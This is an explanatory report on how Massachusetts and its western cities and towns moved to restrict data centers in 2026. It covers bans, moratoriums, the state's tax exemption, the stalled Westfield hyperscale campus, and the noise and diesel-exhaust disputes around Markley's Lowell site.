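# Data center restrictions in Massachusetts and its western cities and towns, 2026

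## What were Massachusetts and its western communities deciding in December 2026?

In early December 2026, the Massachusetts Legislature and several western cities and towns were writing rules for large data centers, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all of these rules dated from that year. In *Bracing for the data center boom*, published on 4 December in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Northampton's newspaper, Klein (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to draft them as worry grew over an industry once considered unlikely to come to Massachusetts. That doubt was reasonable because commercial customers in the state pay about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, compared with 15 cents nationally, and land prices are among the highest in the country.

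The "boom" in that headline is a forecast. CAI's *Awaiting Data* (2026), a public radio report from October, set out to explain why New England had no AI data center boom, "at least not yet". The Energy Consumer's Bulletin's *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?*, a post on an advocacy blog about New England energy, says the main reason is that developers go where power is cheap. It adds that they may turn to New England as they run out of sites in cheaper regions.

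In 2026, western Massachusetts had a couple of specific data center projects and a great deal of anticipation. Servistar Realties planned a campus in Westfield that could attract up to $4 billion in investment, according to GBH's *Tax change lifts plans for hyperscale data center campus in Westfield* (2025). In Holyoke, a proposal for a much smaller site beside the Connecticut River met weeks of opposition. Opponents packed the council chamber on 16 June and cheered as the city banned AI data centers altogether, according to Gelinas's *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026).

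Other communities followed, mostly with temporary measures. Northampton's council voted unanimously on 5 November for a yearlong moratorium, a halt on approvals while the city studies the matter. Cammalleri (2026), in *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*, reported that Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield had already done the same, and that Holyoke and Shutesbury had imposed bans. It is a little unclear whether Shutesbury's measure is a ban, because BINJ's *Can Massachusetts Avoid Data Center Distress Seen In Other States?*, published before the town voted in May, called it a moratorium. Athol, on the eastern edge of the region, adopted a one-year pause on 30 November.

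Deerfield was not in a hurry. On 2 December its town administrator, Christopher Dunne, told the Selectboard, the town's elected executive board, "I don't think we're at the hair-on-fire moment in Deerfield for it." Marietta (2026) reported in *Deerfield looks into data center concerns* that the town would gather information before reopening its bylaws, and that the Planning Board chair preferred this to banning data centers outright.

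In December, towns like Deerfield were still deciding whether to act at all. Communities with moratoriums, each lasting about a year, had to decide what permanent rules, if any, would replace them. In Boston, a small group of legislators had until 5 January 2027 to agree on an energy bill that could set terms for data centers across the state.

### Data centers and megawatts

WBUR's *Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns* (2026) describes data centers as server hubs that process and store data. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing files, running websites or, increasingly, running AI models. A large data center is essentially a warehouse for servers and their chips, storage and networking equipment. Technology companies build the biggest, called "hyperscale" data centers, for cloud computing and AI. Many of these are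 over a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a memo for local officials who want to slow the industry down.

The Markley Group runs the state's largest data center in Lowell, northwest of Boston. Holyoke has for years had the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which universities use for research, and the city exempted the center from its ban, according to WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026). (The Pioneer Valley is the part of the Connecticut River valley in western Massachusetts.) Holyoke's ban covers AI data centers, Greenfield's pause covers "large" ones and Northampton's covers commercial ones, so a data center covered by one city's rule may not be covered by another's.

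People in the industry usually measure a data center's size in megawatts (MW) rather than square feet. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, as miles per hour is a rate of travel. One megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, roughly what a thousand microwave ovens draw running at once. The amount of electricity used is the rate multiplied by the time, so a data center that draws 1 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours.

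The comparison below expresses the data center sizes that matter in the state's debate in terms of household electricity use. It assumes a home uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month, or 7.2 megawatt-hours a year, a round figure that is about right for Massachusetts.

| Size of data center | Electricity in a year at full power | Homes that would use as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MW, the limit in the town of Mansfield | 17,520 megawatt-hours | about 2,400 |
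| 20 MW, the Holyoke proposal | 175,200 megawatt-hours | about 24,000 |
| 25 MW, the size above which new state permit conditions apply | 219,000 megawatt-hours | about 30,000 |
| 200 MW, an example of a hyperscale campus | 1,752,000 megawatt-hours | about 243,000 |

Holyoke had about 38,000 residents at the 2020 census, or some 15,000 homes at two and a half people per home. The 20 MW site could therefore have used over one and a half times as much electricity as all the city's homes. This somewhat overstates the site's relative demand, because few data centers run at full power all year and because the city's factories, shops and schools also use electricity. Even so, the site would have been a very large customer for a city of Holyoke's size, though it was small by the industry's standards. A hyperscale campus is ten times larger.

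### Who decides what

Holyoke, Northampton, Easthampton, Westfield and Greenfield are all cities, though news reports often refer to "towns" acting against data centers, as does the subheading on Klein's article. In Massachusetts, whether a community is a city or a town determines who votes.

In a city, the elected council passes local laws, called ordinances, after other bodies review the proposals. In Northampton, the Planning Board and the council's Committee on Legislative Matters both unanimously recommended the moratorium before the full council took it up (Cammalleri, 2026, *Northampton data center moratorium*). Greenfield's measure went through its Planning Board on a 4–1 vote, according to Norman's newspaper column *Pushback* (2026). The city's Economic Development Committee then recommended it to the council (Schofield, 2026, *Greenfield City Council to consider data center moratorium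 following governor's order*). Westfield's council had to pass its moratorium twice, and the mayor then signed it.

In most towns, voters pass local laws, called bylaws, at a town meeting. In Athol, the planning board voted in August to send a draft moratorium to the town's lawyer for review (Athol Daily News, 2026, *Athol Planning Board advances data center moratorium*). On 30 November, the vast majority of the 172 voters at a Special Town Meeting approved it (Vine, 2026, *Athol voters approve data center moratorium*). Northfield was at an earlier stage, and its planning board held a public hearing on a draft moratorium on 20 October (Hoffman, 2026, *Northfield Planning Board reviews draft data center moratorium, ADU bylaws*). A few places mix the town and city forms of government. East Longmeadow is called a town but has a Town Council, which by October had written to the Planning Board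 about possible regulations and definitions (Tuohy, 2026, *East Longmeadow Town Council discusses prohibiting data centers*).

Planning boards are thus involved at the start of nearly every local measure. They hold hearings, draft proposals and make recommendations, but the council or town meeting takes the final vote on a moratorium or ban.

Cities and towns control what someone may build on a given piece of land. They have much less say over the tax breaks that attract a project or the price of power in the region, where the state has a role. The AI Now Institute's *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers*, a toolkit for campaigners and officials who want stricter rules, similarly assigns the proposal, construction, expansion and operation of individual data centers to local ordinances. It assigns statewide economic development and transparency to state government.

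Governor Maura Healey directs the state's executive agencies, including those that issue environmental and other state permits. On 25 June 2026 her administration published the Framework, a statement of what it expects from data center developers. It is meant to guide state agencies and municipalities when they evaluate proposals, as well as the Department of Public Utilities, which regulates electric companies. It supplements existing state and local permit rules and does not replace them. At the same time, the Greenfield Recorder reported, the administration stopped accepting applications for the state's data center tax exemption until further notice.

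Healey went further on 8 September with Executive Order 658, which makes state permits for data centers above 25 MW depend on the Framework and on an agreement with the host community. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Healey order subjects proposed data centers to local approvals* (2026) reports that developers need local approval before they can move on to state permits. The order gives communities more control over the biggest projects, but it would not have covered the 20 MW proposal in Holyoke. The city's own rules are still the main control on a site of that size.

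The Legislature can change state law, which neither the governor nor a city council can do. The tax exemption it created in 2024 remains law while the governor refuses applications. In 2026 the House and the Senate passed different versions of an energy affordability bill with provisions on data centers. A conference committee, a small group of representatives and senators, is to merge them into one. In *Legislators continue negotiations on several key bills*, a report for the association that represents the state's cities and towns, Ouellette (2026) explains that each chamber then votes on the compromise and cannot amend it. Legislators outside the committee will therefore be able to reject the data center provisions only by voting down the whole bill.

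Some communities, including Westfield, own their electric utility, a municipal light plant that sets its own rates. Servistar, the developer, told the Westfield mayor's office that its campus would be an "Independent Customer" of Westfield Gas & Electric, with no direct connection to the utility's distribution system. The company said existing customers would therefore bear no cost, but residents at the council's July meeting were clearly not satisfied with that assurance. Owning the utility gives a city a second say in such a project, as the seller of the power or at least as a party to the arrangements.

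### The tools in use

Massachusetts officials had adopted six kinds of restriction by December 2026:

- A pause, or moratorium, stops new approvals for a fixed time, usually a year.
- A ban prohibits data centers, or some class of them, with no end date.
- A size limit allows small data centers and prohibits those above a set number of megawatts.
- A special permit requirement lets a local board approve, refuse or attach conditions to each project.
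- Conditions on state permits oblige the developer of a large site to satisfy the state and the host community first.
- Loss of tax relief leaves a project legal but makes it more expensive.

Communities can combine these approaches or move from one to another, as Holyoke may do. Meg Magrath-Smith, who chairs the Holyoke council's Ordinance Committee, told WAMC that the idea was to put the ban in place, study the issue, and then perhaps write an ordinance like the one in Mansfield, a town in southeastern Massachusetts that permits only small data centers. Although a ban has no end date, a council can replace it, and a moratorium can lead to permanent rules.

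### Dates from the tax law to the legislative deadline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A state law creates the data center tax exemption | BINJ |
| About February 2026 | Lowell adopts a one-year moratorium, the first in the state | Norman; BINJ |
| April or May 2026 | Mansfield adopts its 2 MW limit | WAMC; Norman |
| 16 June 2026 | Holyoke bans AI data centers | Gelinas |
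| 25 June 2026 | Healey issues the Framework and freezes the tax exemption | Greenfield Recorder |
| Early July 2026 | The Senate passes its energy affordability bill | Greenfield Recorder |
| 6 July 2026 | Westfield's council gives final approval to a one-year moratorium | WAMC |
| 8 September 2026 | Healey signs Executive Order 658 | Daily Hampshire Gazette |
| 5 November 2026 | Northampton adopts a one-year moratorium | Cammalleri |
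| 30 November 2026 | Athol's town meeting adopts a one-year moratorium | Vine |
| 5 January 2027 | Deadline for the conference committee on the energy bill | Ouellette |

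## Why would developers build in a state with expensive electricity and land?

Electricity is the biggest running cost of a data center. BusinessWest (2021), a regional business magazine, put it at 50% to 60% of operating costs in a profile of the proposed Westfield campus, followed by property taxes at 10% to 15%. Commercial power costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in Massachusetts, compared with 15 cents nationally, so the state seems an unlikely place to build a data center.

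Expensive land is much less of an obstacle. The Westfield campus would cover about 155 acres and cost at least $2.5 billion. Even at $500,000 an acre, a deliberately high guess, the land would cost $78 million, or about 3% of the total. Developers have a harder time finding a big, industrially zoned site next to high-voltage power lines.

### What the power would cost

A 20 MW data center like the one proposed in Holyoke would use 175,200 megawatt-hours of electricity a year at full power. That would cost about $42 million at the Massachusetts price and about $26 million at the national price, a difference of nearly $16 million a year.

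Even the national average is more than the industry likes to pay. The commercial developer Adam Winstanley said in *AI Hallucination?* (2025), an investigation by the western Massachusetts news site The Shoestring, that operators typically look for power at 5 to 10 cents. The table below applies these prices to the 20 MW site and to a 300 MW campus, roughly the size Servistar planned for Westfield.

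| Price per kilowatt-hour | 20 MW for a year | 300 MW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, the low end of what operators want | $9 million | $131 million |
| 10 cents, the high end | $18 million | $263 million |
| 15 cents, the national commercial average | $26 million | $394 million |
| 24 cents, the Massachusetts commercial average | $42 million | $631 million |

A data center might pay less than 24 cents, though. That figure is an average over all commercial customers, most of which are shops, offices and other fairly small users that get their electricity over local wires and pay to maintain them. A very large customer can connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines and buy its power on the wholesale market.

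Servistar planned to avoid paying New England's retail electricity prices. Its chief executive, Erik Bartone, told BusinessWest (2021) that the region had no data centers of the scale Servistar planned mainly because of "very high retail electricity costs," high property taxes and regulation. His firm's business was buying wholesale electricity for large customers and managing their demand to lower the cost.

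Developers can also seek a lower price from a municipal light plant. Holyoke and Westfield each have one, and BusinessWest's 2026 editorial *Exercise Caution with Data Centers* described both cities as having "comparatively cheap power, and lots of it." Each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour would save a 20 MW site about $1.75 million a year, but a light plant would have to charge nine cents less than the state's commercial average to match the national one. In Westfield, the utility's ordinary rates might not have applied to Servistar's campus, because the company meant to bypass the local distribution system.

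### The tax exemption

The 2024 law exempts qualifying data centers from Massachusetts' 6.25% sales tax. Data centers make many taxable purchases, and the exemption saves them $62.5 million on every $1 billion they would otherwise be taxed on. The law took effect on 20 November 2024, when Governor Healey signed it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Qualified Data Center Purchases Now Eligible for Massachusetts Sales and Use Tax* (2025).

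The detailed rules came much later, in the Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *400 CMR 9.00*, a regulation dated 27 March 2026. The owner or operator of a data center applies to that office for certification. To qualify, the data center must meet these conditions:

- Its buildings add up to at least 100,000 square feet, on one parcel of land or on parcels that touch.
- It is new, or the owner has substantially rebuilt it.
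- The project costs at least $50 million within ten years of certification. Land, construction and equipment all count.
- The owner or operator creates or maintains at least 100 permanent full-time jobs in Massachusetts within five years.

The building also needs backup power, fire suppression and controlled entry, which any serious data center would have anyway.

An employee counts if he or she works for the owner or operator anywhere in Massachusetts, not just at the data center. Existing jobs count too, so a company with a large office in Boston could apparently qualify without hiring anyone. Contractors do not count. Employees of companies that only rent space in the building do not seem to count either, because an employee's wages must come from the owner or operator.

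A certified data center pays no sales tax on equipment, software, construction or electricity. Equipment includes servers, cables, cooling systems, substations, generators, batteries and security cameras. The electricity exemption alone would save a 20 MW site about $2.6 million a year at 24 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Each building on a campus gets its own 20-year exemption, and for every building after the first, the 20 years start when that building opens. Servistar's original schedule had the last of its ten buildings opening in 2038. If the state had certified the campus on that schedule, server purchases for that building would have been tax-free until the end of 2058.

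Officials have little room to refuse. They may deny an application only if the project fails the conditions, and they must give the applicant 30 days to fix the problem. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 70*, the statute behind the regulation, an application is automatically approved if the state does not decide on it within 60 days, which the regulation extends to 60 business days. Applicants must estimate their peak demand and annual electricity use and list any commitments to build new power plants in New England, but this information is for planning, and a heavy load on the grid is not a ground for denial. GBH reported in August 2025 that an earlier draft mentioned written confirmation from the utility that the grid could handle the project. The final list of required information does not include it.

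If a data center falls well short on investment or jobs, the state can revoke its certification. The owner then owes the tax on that year's purchases, plus any interest and penalties. The regulation does not provide for recovering the savings from earlier years, so a project could miss its targets and still save a lot of tax.

The program opened in May 2026, 18 months after the law. Eric Paley, the secretary of economic development, told CommonWealth Beacon that the incentives were "pretty strong" and that AI infrastructure mattered to the state's long-term economic success. Governor Healey closed the program to new applications on 25 June, so developers had less than two months to apply. In her office's *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (2026), she said she was halting the incentive until the state had strong protections against higher gas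 and electric bills.

At the end of November, the Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's web page for the program, *Massachusetts Qualified Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption*, still had a notice that the office would take no applications "until further notice" while it brought its rules into line with the Framework. Officials cannot reject a qualifying project over its effect on electricity bills, so refusing all applications was perhaps the only quick way to stop one. Section 70 does not expressly allow this, and a developer might argue in court that the 60-day period runs despite the pause. The energy bill in the conference committee could settle the matter by changing the exemption.

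For a project like Holyoke's, the exemption does little to offset the price of power. The BusinessWest editorial put that project's cost at $200 million. If all of it were taxable, the exemption would save $12.5 million once, while power at the state's average price would cost nearly $16 million extra every year. Other states have tax breaks too. GBH cited a count of 32 states with subsidies for data centers, so Massachusetts was mostly removing a disadvantage.

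The state does not seem to have expected many applicants. Its list of tax breaks, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Exemption for Sales of Equipment, Software, and Electricity*, lists the cost of the exemption as 17.0, presumably in millions of dollars, in each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027. That corresponds to about $272 million of taxable spending a year, which is small compared with the cost of a hyperscale campus.

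### The Westfield campus

The exemption exists largely because of one project, proposed by Servistar Realties. The company's three equal owners, Bartone, Paul Corey and Connecticut state senator John Fonfara, all came from Connecticut's energy business. They looked at sites in Connecticut, Rhode Island and Massachusetts before choosing the north side of Westfield in about 2020. A broker, Demetrios Panteleakis, then spent about 14 months quietly negotiating with the ten or eleven landowners, and the developers brought the plan to the city in May 2021.

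The plan was very large for Westfield, where electricity use peaks at 85 MW. O'Brien (2021), also in BusinessWest, described ten buildings with 2.7 million square feet of space and a groundbreaking in 2023. *Westfield Lands $2.7 Billion Data Campus* (Kinney, 2021) reported that the first building would open in 2024 and the last in 2038, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. By 2025 the estimate had become $2.5 billion to $4 billion. The Shoestring reported that the campus would draw four to five times as much power as all of Westfield, and ten times as much as a 30 MW data center that Markley runs in Boston. These comparisons differ slightly, but they imply a draw of between 300 and 425 MW.

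Servistar's *DHCD 121A Application* (2021), which it filed to get a local tax deal, describes its data center site as mostly vacant land in an industrial zone by the airport, surrounded by distribution warehouses. Two 115,000-volt lines belonging to Eversource, a large New England utility, cross the property. But the land sits on top of the Barnes Aquifer and includes wetlands and habitat of the eastern box turtle. Only 90 of the 155 acres were fit to build on, according to The Westfield News' *Public hearing Thursday for $2.7B data center project*.

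The power lines were the main attraction. Servistar would build a dedicated substation to take electricity directly from them. At a public hearing in 2021, the project's leaders called the energy costs available through ISO New England, the organization that runs the region's grid and wholesale market, "very attractive." Low costs mattered because, at average commercial prices, electricity for a 300 MW campus would cost $237 million a year more in Massachusetts than in the country as a whole, far more than any tax break under discussion would have saved.

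Westfield dealt with the project quickly. The Planning Board voted unanimously for a special permit and site plan on 19 October 2021, The Westfield News reported. The same month, the City Council conditionally approved a 40-year agreement for Servistar to make fixed payments instead of normal property taxes. State law allows this on "blighted" land. Servistar needed the site's high-voltage lines for the project, but argued that the lines and the wet, loose soil qualified the land as blighted.

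Under the agreement, the company would pay $352 million over 40 years, an average of $8.8 million a year, and would owe no property tax on its computers. The Shoestring called this a small fraction of what a project of that size would otherwise owe. Dave Flaherty, a councilor who voted against the agreement, said the developers had presented the terms as "take it or leave it," although state officials had told him the council could negotiate. The 40 years would begin only when the campus opened, and the agreement set no deadline for starting construction. Boston can withdraw such a deal if the developer has not started building within a year.

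The remaining obstacle was the state sales tax. Connecticut had exempted data centers from its sales tax in 2021, and some Westfield councilors suspected that Servistar was using their city to get better terms elsewhere. In 2022, Servistar and its consultant, a quasi-public agency called the Westmass Area Development Corporation, were the only organizations to report lobbying on a Massachusetts exemption. Servistar spent $180,000 on lobbying from 2022 to 2024. Jeff Daley, who runs Westmass, said in 2024 that data center operators "won't even look at Massachusetts" without an exemption.

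Daley estimated that the exemption could save operators up to $30 million a year on equipment. At the 6.25% sales tax rate, they would have to buy $480 million of equipment every year to save that much. But Daley also put the project's computer costs at $500 million to $750 million and said data centers replace this equipment every three to five years. That works out to savings of roughly $6 million to $16 million a year. The $30 million figure is easier to reach if it includes the tax on electricity.

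The Legislature passed the exemption, but the campus had been in trouble for years and still did not go ahead. Servistar had pulled out of the study of its grid connection in February 2022 and never filed for its state environmental permits. When Westfield mailed the company its special permit, it came back marked "refused." At the end of 2024, weeks after Healey signed the law, the Secretary of the Commonwealth's office dissolved Servistar's company for failing to file annual reports, a step that a company can reverse. Fonfara said in March 2025 that the project had been dead for two years for lack of financing and that he was no longer involved.

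Daley gave a different account in August 2025, saying that Servistar was courting companies like Microsoft and Google and that preliminary work might start in about six months. By December he would not discuss the project because Westmass no longer had a contract on it. Mayor Michael McCabe told CommonWealth Beacon in early 2026 that the city was "still in a holding pattern."

Servistar began meeting the mayor again in the first half of 2026 and asked the Planning Board to extend its permit by three years. The original permit was good for three years and a statewide extension had added two, so it would lapse in October 2026 unless the company started work or got more time. About a hundred tradesmen rallied for the project on 15 September and outnumbered the residents who had come to oppose it, according to a photo caption in *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* (Paleologopoulos, 2026).

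In mid-October the Westfield Planning Board unanimously refused to extend Servistar's special permit, for lack of good cause, according to Porter (2026) in *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*. Without the extension, the campus had "no path forward," Bishop (2026) wrote in *Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for hyperscale data center project*. On 4 November Servistar's lawyer appealed by filing a complaint against the board's members in the Land Court, which hears real estate disputes, as Porter reported in *Servistar files Land Court appeal of denial of permit extension* (2026).

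Servistar could instead apply for a new permit, but Westfield's one-year moratorium presumably rules that out until mid-2027. The 2021 permit is worth suing over because it predates the moratorium. Even if Servistar won, it would still lack a grid connection. The general manager of Westfield Gas & Electric said in 2025 that rejoining the queue and finishing the study would take at least two years.

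### Is a boom coming?

One developer had not started building by December 2026. Massachusetts had 55 data centers early in the year, according to a count by the research company Baxtel cited in CommonWealth Beacon, and none of them was hyperscale. Markley's site in Lowell is less than a fifth the size of Google's in Council Bluffs, Iowa, according to GBH's *In one Mass city the fight over a data center* (2026). GBH called the Lowell site the largest data center of its kind in the state, while CommonWealth Beacon and The Shoestring said Markley's Boston site was the largest. Both are much smaller than the one planned for Westfield.

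In western Massachusetts, the Westfield project was in court and Holyoke had banned the kind of data center a developer wanted to build there. The largest proposal in the state was farther east, in the central Massachusetts town of Sutton, where plans for a 900 MW, $16 billion campus became public in November. According to CBS News' *900-megawatt data center campus proposal for central Massachusetts town*, the backer is the Kraft Group, the company of Robert Kraft, who owns the New England Patriots football team. Savage (2026), in *‘I will leave’*, reported that the campus would be one of the largest data centers in the country and that residents were already fighting it. At full power it would use as much electricity as about 1.1 million homes.

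ISO New England expected data centers to add about 400 MW of demand across all six New England states by 2040, CommonWealth Beacon reported in early 2026. The Sutton campus alone would use more than twice that much, and Westfield's would use most or all of it. If either is built at full size, the forecast was too low. But the forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen, and developers often announce projects they never build, such as the one in Westfield.

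State officials have also considered a much larger figure. In December 2025, Josh Ryor, an assistant energy secretary, showed environmental groups slides that said data centers could raise the state's peak demand by 25%. That peak is roughly 12,000 MW, so the increase would be about 3,000 MW, over seven times what ISO New England expected for the whole region. The slides described what could happen, so the two figures may not conflict, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the scale of future demand is.

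Requests to connect to the grid are usually better evidence than announcements that a developer intends to build, because a large site can't draw power until the developer has gone through a technical study. Servistar announced its plan for Westfield in 2021 and dropped its study within a year.

Winstanley, the developer who gave the 5 to 10 cent range, doubts that a boom will come. "It'll never happen in New England," he said. He has worked in commercial real estate for 33 years, with Amazon among his clients, and in 2024 he looked into building a data center elsewhere in Westfield. He told The Shoestring that he gave up on the idea because the region's power was too expensive and its substations dated from 1975 and were running at 90% of capacity.

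Connecticut's experience gives him some support. Three years after the state introduced a tax exemption in 2021, only one company, the insurer Cigna, had used it, according to a Middletown Press report cited by GBH. A tax break alone evidently does not bring data centers to New England. But most of that period came before the recent surge in demand for AI computing, and someone has just proposed to spend $16 billion in Sutton, so "never" seems too strong.

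At average commercial prices, the Sutton developers would pay about $1.9 billion a year for 900 MW in Massachusetts, compared with $1.2 billion nationally, so they presumably have a cheaper source of power in mind. They also have more to gain from the tax exemption than Servistar did. If all $16 billion were taxable, which it surely isn't, the exemption would be worth $1 billion, but they cannot currently apply for it.

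## What do residents fear, what do supporters expect, and what does the evidence show?

Lowell is the best place in Massachusetts to check these fears and hopes. The Markley Group moved into a disused pasta factory there in 2015 and now runs a 352,000-square-foot data center on 14 acres in a dense residential area. Two neighbors disagree about it in RTL Today's *Noise, fumes, dust, and water mist* (2026), an AFP news agency report. Eileen Castle, 82, who lives next door, complained that it had ruined her backyard. Louis Haas, a contractor a few streets away, was grateful to Markley for redeveloping an abandoned site that he said was rife with drug use.

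Markley's site in Lowell is far smaller than a hyperscale campus, so it is a better guide to smaller projects. *Massachusetts Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of local pauses, reports finding no public figure for the site's capacity in megawatts. The site resembles the Holyoke proposal, which would have put a modest data center in a former paper company's complex.

### Electricity bills

A large new user of electricity can raise other people's bills through the regional market. ISO New England calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Extra demand brings in more expensive plants, which raises the price of every megawatt-hour. The region also pays power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. A higher peak means buying more of this capacity, usually at a higher price. Utilities all over New England pass these costs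 on to customers, so a data center in Sutton could raise bills in Northampton regardless of Northampton's zoning.

Bills can also rise when a data center needs new substations and power lines, because other customers cover whatever part of the cost it doesn't pay. National Grid, Lowell's electric utility, upgraded 199 utility poles to deliver more power to Markley, CommonWealth Beacon reported. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, the industry's growth has left ratepayers with $5 billion in costs for planned transmission projects.

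But a new user can lower bills too. Much of what a utility spends on poles and wires stays the same however much electricity it sells, so another big customer spreads the cost more thinly. Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on its wires and sells 500,000 megawatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 20 MW data center then adds 175,200 megawatt-hours of sales. These figures are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on:

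| Extra yearly cost of serving the data center | Wires charge per kilowatt-hour | Effect on a home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 cents | saves about $190 |
| $5 million | 8.1 cents | saves about $130 |
| $17.5 million | 10 cents | no change |
| $25 million | 11.1 cents | costs about $80 more |

This example assumes that everyone pays the same wires charge per kilowatt-hour, but large users usually pay less than homes do, which shrinks the savings. A campus that bypasses the local wires, as Servistar planned to do in Westfield, would pay little or nothing toward their upkeep.

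State Senator Vanna Howard of Lowell told the Senate that some residents near the Markley data center had seen their electric bills rise by more than 50%, according to The New Bedford Light. National Grid charges those homes the same delivery rates as similar homes in other towns it serves, so living near the data center shouldn't raise a bill by itself. Higher fuel prices or a cold winter could also cause such an increase. To find Markley's share of the increase, someone would have to compare these bills with those of similar homes elsewhere.

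Virginia's $5 billion shows that grid costs can be large, but Virginia has hundreds of data centers, many enormous. A single 20 MW site would add less than 0.2% to Massachusetts' peak demand of roughly 12,000 MW, and its effect on regional prices would probably be too small to notice. The 900 MW campus in Sutton would add 7.5%. For a home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $72 a year to the bill.

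In winter, New England's gas-fired power plants and home furnaces compete for limited pipeline capacity, and wholesale prices can climb steeply. Data centers run around the clock all year, so they would add to demand at those times. Matt Kakley, a spokesman for ISO New England, told CommonWealth Beacon that the slow arrival of data centers gave the region time to see how other grids handled them.

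Governor Healey says data centers have "got to be able to create their own power" and pay for it. This would protect other customers from higher bills if the new supply matched the new demand. Dan Dolan, who heads the trade group for New England's power generators, pointed out that natural gas powers the vast majority of American data centers. An on-site gas plant could keep other customers' bills from rising but expose neighbors to more noise and exhaust.

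### Noise

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The fans, pumps and cooling towers that remove it run around the clock, making a constant hum. Backup generators are louder but run only occasionally.

Some of Markley's equipment stands less than 100 feet from homes, according to Conservation Law Foundation's *Lowell Residents File Lawsuit Challenging Data Center Expansion* (2026). Jake Fortes, who lives in his childhood home next to the site, told WBUR that the cooling systems sounded like an idling jet and that he could feel them through the walls. Conservation Law Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief and Petition for Review* (2026), which the environmental group helped residents file in April, alleges that the noise wakes people up. The noise is worst in summer, when the cooling works hardest and neighbors without air conditioning must choose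 between noise and heat.

Markley told AFP that its generators produce about 44 decibels, "quieter than a soft conversation three feet away." Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't address the main complaint, which is about cooling equipment that never stops. A noise reading also means little without the location where it was taken. Massachusetts generally limits noise to 10 decibels above the background level.

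Fortes took noise readings for a year, and the residents say the readings regularly exceeded the legal limits. A hearing officer at the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) refused to admit their noise expert's evidence and recommended deciding the case without a hearing, so the state never really tested the readings against Markley's figure. A court may have to, because other residents filed a proposed class action over the noise on 27 May, according to *Markley Lowell Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over ‘Noise Pollution’*.

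Small data centers elsewhere have caused similar disputes. *Michigan Data Center Faces Class Action Lawsuit* describes a suit over a 30 MW site in Dowagiac, not much bigger than the one proposed in Holyoke. Tom's Hardware reported that a Michigan operator, apparently the same one, had been fined for breaking a noise ordinance and had offered to buy the homes of unhappy neighbors. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that residents in some recent suits live half a mile to a mile from the data centers.

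The loudest figures come from Mississippi, where residents measured up to 70 decibels, according to *Data Centers in the Crosshairs*, a review by another law firm, Crowell & Moring. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, so that is about 400 times as much as Markley's figure. But the defendants there were running gas turbines to power data centers, and had gone from three turbines to 57 in less than a year, while Lowell's diesel generators are for emergencies.

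### Air pollution from diesel generators

Markley's customers pay for service that continues through a power failure. The company therefore keeps diesel generators and enough fuel to run them for days. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can trigger asthma.

The disputed state permit allows Markley to run 27 generators for up to 70 hours a year each and emit up to 42.92 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in total. The federal Clean Air Act would require a more extensive review at 50 tons, and the residents' complaint quotes Markley's explanation that the 70-hour limit keeps the site below that level. At the previous limit of 100 hours, 27 generators could have emitted about 61 tons.

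These are maximums, and actual emissions could be much lower. Markley told AFP that the generators run only for a five-minute test each week. Without any outages, each would run for a little over four hours a year. If they pollute at the hourly rate the permit implies, all 27 generators together would emit about 2.7 tons a year, or 6% of what the permit allows.

The expansion also doesn't increase the total permitted running time, even though it adds generators. The earlier permit allowed 19 generators to run 100 hours each, or 1,900 hours in total, and the new one allows 1,890. During a long blackout, though, more generators could run at once, and the neighbors would breathe more exhaust in a short time.

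Much therefore depends on whether Markley's records are accurate, which the residents dispute. They allege that the company's logs omit four generators and some periods when neighbors saw generators running. They also say that Markley told the state in May 2025 that it had seven generators on site, and that drone footage from June showed 21. A MassDEP engineer counted 22 that September, three more than the permit then allowed. The state had earlier fined the company $500 for repeatedly failing to file an emissions report.

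In a more serious case, Hale (2026) reported in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine* that the state penalized a Vineland data center after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits. Regulators who rely on what companies report can miss a lot of equipment.

WBUR cited Harvard researchers who projected that a Virginia data center could cause up to $99 million in health damage a year while obeying state air rules. That estimate can't simply be applied to Lowell, because the damage depends on how much fuel a site burns, what kind, and how many people live downwind.

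The Lowell neighborhood already had dirty air. Federal data cited in the complaint put the surrounding blocks in the 97th percentile nationally for both nitrogen oxide emissions and closeness to traffic. These rankings include pollution from every source, so they don't measure Markley's share, but they explain why the residents want the state to consider the generators together with existing pollution. One plaintiff with asthma and another lung condition says she went from using an inhaler about once every five months to using it daily after the 2025 expansion. Her account is a reason to monitor the air, but one case can't establish that the expansion caused the change.

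### The challenge to Markley's permit

Markley began with seven generators. MassDEP approved more in stages, bringing the total to 19 in March 2025, and approved another eight that July. MassDEP's *Recommended Final Decision* (2025) describes these eight as part of an expansion to serve clients' growing use of AI. In New England News Collaborative's *Residents want a judge to pause Lowell data center expansion* (2026), the company's chief executive, Jeff Markley, used a different baseline, saying that the city had approved 31 generators about a decade ago and that only 23 were on the site, two of them not yet working.

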